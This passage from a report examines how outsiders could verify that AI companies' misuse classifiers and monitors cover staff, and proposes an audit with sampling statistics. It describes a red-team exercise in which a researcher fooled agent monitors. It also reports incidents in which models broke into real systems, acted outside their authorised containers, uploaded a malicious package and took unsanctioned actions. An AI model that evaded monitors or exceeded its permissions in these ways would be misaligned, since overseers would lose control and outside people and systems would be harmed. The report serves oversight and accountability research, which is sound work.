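The later reviews are harder to check. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose the redactions,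 and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know METR's conclusions and roughly how much evidence is missing, but they can't retrace the reasoning.

One METR exercise came closer to testing what an employee could get away with. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat the software that monitors its AI agents. Acting in place of a model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, according to METR (2026). METR added that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so current models would find it very hard to do the same. The result is less reassuring about employees than about models, because employees can plan in their heads, while models do much of their planning in text that a monitor can read.

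### The Trust's unused power

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, could ask for a review of the subjects METR has not covered. Since version 3.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 29 April 2026, the Trust has been able to request external reviews of risk reports, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for the reviewers it selects. The company must also brief the Trust regularly.

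The Trust had not requested a review of the August report when thezvi and The Next Web wrote about it that month. METR later reviewed two of the report's sections, but this does not show that the Trust had used its power to request a review. The chapter on chemical and biological weapons is the obvious candidate for a request, because Anthropic has already had to correct its February rating of that risk.

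### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving METR much closer access, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes as "employee-like". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and desks and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand, and it decides what falls into those categories.

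These terms are better than those of the October review of the misalignment section. In that review, Jurkovic and colleagues had only the report to work from, and Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it made no redactions.

The new arrangement could also let an evaluator with an internal account type a request that the biology classifier blocks for customers and see whether it goes through. One result would prove little, because Anthropic may configure evaluators' accounts differently from employees'. A misuse classifier is part of the software around a model, and Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, has said that someone who tests only the model may miss the effect of that software, according to EconoTimes.

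Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and is too close to the company. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those people. An accountant with such ties might have to decline an audit.

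Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms, which at least rule out a veto. The worry about independence matters most when a reviewer has to judge whether a risk is "low", and less when they check whether a classifier blocked a request, since another auditor could repeat that test. But METR still needs Anthropic's permission to run such a test.

Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. SecureBio has the most relevant expertise for checking a biology classifier, but Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether SecureBio's work includes requests from staff.

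### The investigation of the July incidents

METR has a separate agreement to investigate the security tests in which Claude models broke into real systems. Anthropic promised METR wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree.

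The investigation was useful before METR reported anything. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. A company that had to compile a list of exempt staff for an auditor might likewise discover exemptions it had forgotten.

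METR does not appear to have published its findings as of early December 2026. The findings may include little about staff misuse, because the investigation concerns the models' conduct. The access to employees is still promising, since an engineer who is free to talk could explain who may switch off a safeguard and whether anyone records it.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI gave METR narrower access after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. This investigation also examined what models did, and it covered activity from 7 to 13 July and a fixed list of seven questions. METR was due to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited it back twice for more data and experiments. METR could not query the model behind most of the activity, which OpenAI had also withdrawn from its own researchers.

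Google's nearest equivalent is its part in the four-company pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report*. The pilot examined whether AI agents used inside the companies might start operating without permission, so it doesn't show whether Google screens its employees' requests. Google DeepMind may have other outside reviewers, and anyone assessing its claims would need to know who they are and whether they have tested staff accounts.

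### What security certificates examine

Business customers often ask AI companies for a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate, and a company might offer one as evidence that its controls work. These documents mainly cover how an organisation manages its security.

In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm assesses a company's controls against published criteria. The company describes its system and the controls the system relies on. The security criteria always apply, and the company can add those for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, usually several months. For example, the auditor might take a sample of new employees and check that a manager approved each one's access.

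ISO/IEC 27001 is a standard for managing information security. A certification body checks that the company identifies its risks, chooses controls and reviews them regularly. ISO/IEC 42001 applies a similar approach to managing AI, including its effects on people, so it is more relevant here. But auditors assess the company's processes, and the standard does not require a biology classifier.

None of these certificates shows whether a classifier runs on an employee's request. The audit may cover only the commercial product, and the company may not have listed the classifier as a control. Even if the classifier was listed, the auditor might check that someone approved its latest change without sending it a dangerous prompt. Anthropic's contractor platforms could have passed an audit of logins and approvals throughout the classifier gap.

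A SOC 2 report can still be worth requesting, though companies usually share it only under a confidentiality agreement. The relevant details are whether the system description includes internal tools and whether any listed control concerns misuse of a model. An ISO certificate alone is less informative because it gives only a short statement of scope.

### What government evaluators test

Government evaluators have the skills to test a classifier, but so far companies have mostly asked them to test other things. For example, the UK AI Security Institute measured the hacking abilities of Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of the 43 runs. These results are important evidence about the model, but they don't show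 outsiders which employees can use it without those safeguards.

If Anthropic let it, the institute could repeat its attacks on Fable 5's safeguards from employees' accounts and compare the results. Anthropic has already set requirements for outside partners who run pre-release models without cyber safeguards. If it published the equivalent rules for its own staff, evaluators could test against them.

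### What Casar's letters obtained

Rep. Casar wrote to Anthropic on 10 August 2026 about the July incidents, and the company replied on 24 August. Casar (2026) complained in a follow-up on 2 September that Anthropic had withheld the logs and had not fully answered most of the questions.

Casar asked how often in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container, and whether Anthropic had told anyone. That question came close to the subject of staff use, but it went unanswered. Another unanswered question was whether the three known incidents were the only ones, and the fourth incident later showed that they were not.

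In response to the letter, Anthropic did reveal that the earliest of the three incidents happened in April and went undetected for about three months. It started looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic also assured Casar that its production safeguards "would have prevented the behavior". Casar replied that nobody outside the company could evaluate this without the logs.

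Anthropic later supplied some of the missing information. It published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can now examine one of the three incidents in detail. It also reported that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three incidents, and that the classifiers that check autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two. It is unclear how much Casar's letters contributed to these disclosures, since Anthropic was already preparing material for METR.

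A congressional committee can subpoena documents, but a letter from one member has no legal force, so the letter's wording matters a great deal. A company can answer "Do your safeguards cover employees?" with a paragraph about its commitment to safety. It would be harder to evade a question such as "On 1 December, how many employees and contractors could send a biology request that no classifier would block?" A direct answer would be either a number or an admission that the company does not know.

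### Whistleblowers and accidental disclosures

The engineers who maintain a classifier's settings are the most likely to know if it is missing. In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated policy on reporting violations of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and protecting those who report them. The update added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. Asking informally helps an engineer who is unsure whether an exemption is allowed, but people outside the company don't see the answer.

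California's SB 53 protects employees who take serious safety concerns to the authorities, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. A product engineer who noticed an unscreened tool might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, and a contractor could be in an even weaker position.

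Outsiders may learn by accident of a failure that nobody reports, but this is much more likely when a model misbehaves than when an employee misuses one. When Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, 15 outside systems installed it, which left evidence beyond Anthropic's control. An employee who gets a dangerous answer from an internal tool leaves no such evidence.

### An audit that would answer the question

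A convincing check would combine a public list of exemptions, coverage figures and test requests from staff accounts. The list could look like this, with invented entries:

| Team | Model | Classifier switched off | People | Reason | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology testing | Internal-only model | Biology | 12 | Measuring dangerous capabilities | 31 March |
| Classifier training | Helpful-only model | Biology | 25 | Producing training examples | 30 June |
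| Security engineering | Released model | Cyber | 150 | Testing the company's defences | Reviewed every three months |

The company would then publish the share of requests from all other staff that each classifier screened. An auditor could check this figure by counting requests at the servers that run the models and comparing the total with the number that reached each classifier. Counting at the servers would include requests from tools that the company forgot to list.

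The test requests would show whether the classifier actually works on that traffic:

1. The auditor takes the company's list of everyone who can reach a model, including contractors, removes the published exemptions and picks 300 accounts at random.
2. Without warning the teams concerned, the auditor sends a request that should trigger the classifier through every tool each account can use.
3. The auditor sends the same request from an ordinary customer account, to confirm that the classifier blocks it there.
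4. An account passes only if the classifier blocked every request and recorded a flag each time.

A refusal by the model itself would not count as a pass, because training could produce it even if no classifier was running. The auditor also needs to see the classifier's flag, since the setting on Anthropic's contractor platforms turned off both blocking and recording.

Suppose all 300 accounts pass. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

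(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The auditor could therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of accounts lack a working classifier. A single failure among the 300 would raise that limit to about 1.6% and give the auditor a specific fault to investigate.

A limit of 1% still leaves room for trouble. In a company with 3,000 accounts it allows for nearly 30 unscreened people, who might all be on one team. The chance that a random sample of 300 would miss a particular team of 12 entirely is:

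(2,700 ÷ 3,000) × (2,699 ÷ 2,999) × … × (2,689 ÷ 2,989) ≈ 28%

An auditor's tests should include staff accounts from teams with unusual tools or access, and cover every internal tool at least once. Employees who can load model weights on a research machine need a separate check. The results apply only to the period tested, so the auditor would have to return at unannounced times.

### Costs and secrecy

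The test itself is fairly cheap. If each account had three tools and each request took ten minutes to send and record, the work would take:

300 × 3 × 10 minutes = 9,000 minutes = 150 hours

Six evaluators could do that in less than a week. By comparison, METR estimated that it used about $400,000 worth of model tokens to investigate the OpenAI agents. Preparation would cost more than the requests, because engineers would have to build a safe way to send tests with an employee's permissions, lawyers would have to deal with staff privacy, and the security team would need a way to tell tests from real attacks afterwards. The company would also have to keep its exemption list up to date, which it should do anyway.

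Secrecy is a more serious objection. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Leaving names off a public exemption list might not protect exempt employees, because attackers could use professional networking sites to work out who belongs to a team of 12.

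Anthropic's general answer is to let outside evaluators see confidential evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions, and this would also work here. The auditor could see names, tools and test prompts, while the public list grouped small teams together. If the auditor found a gap, the company could fix it before the auditor published the result, as software companies do with security flaws.

Commercial secrecy is a weak reason to withhold the results. Anthropic told METR that it redacted parts of the research assessment to remove information that could speed up other developers. Learning that, for example, 300 of 300 staff accounts passed a test wouldn't help a rival train a better model. The audit contract should therefore bar the company from redacting how many accounts were tested, how many failed and how many people are exempt.
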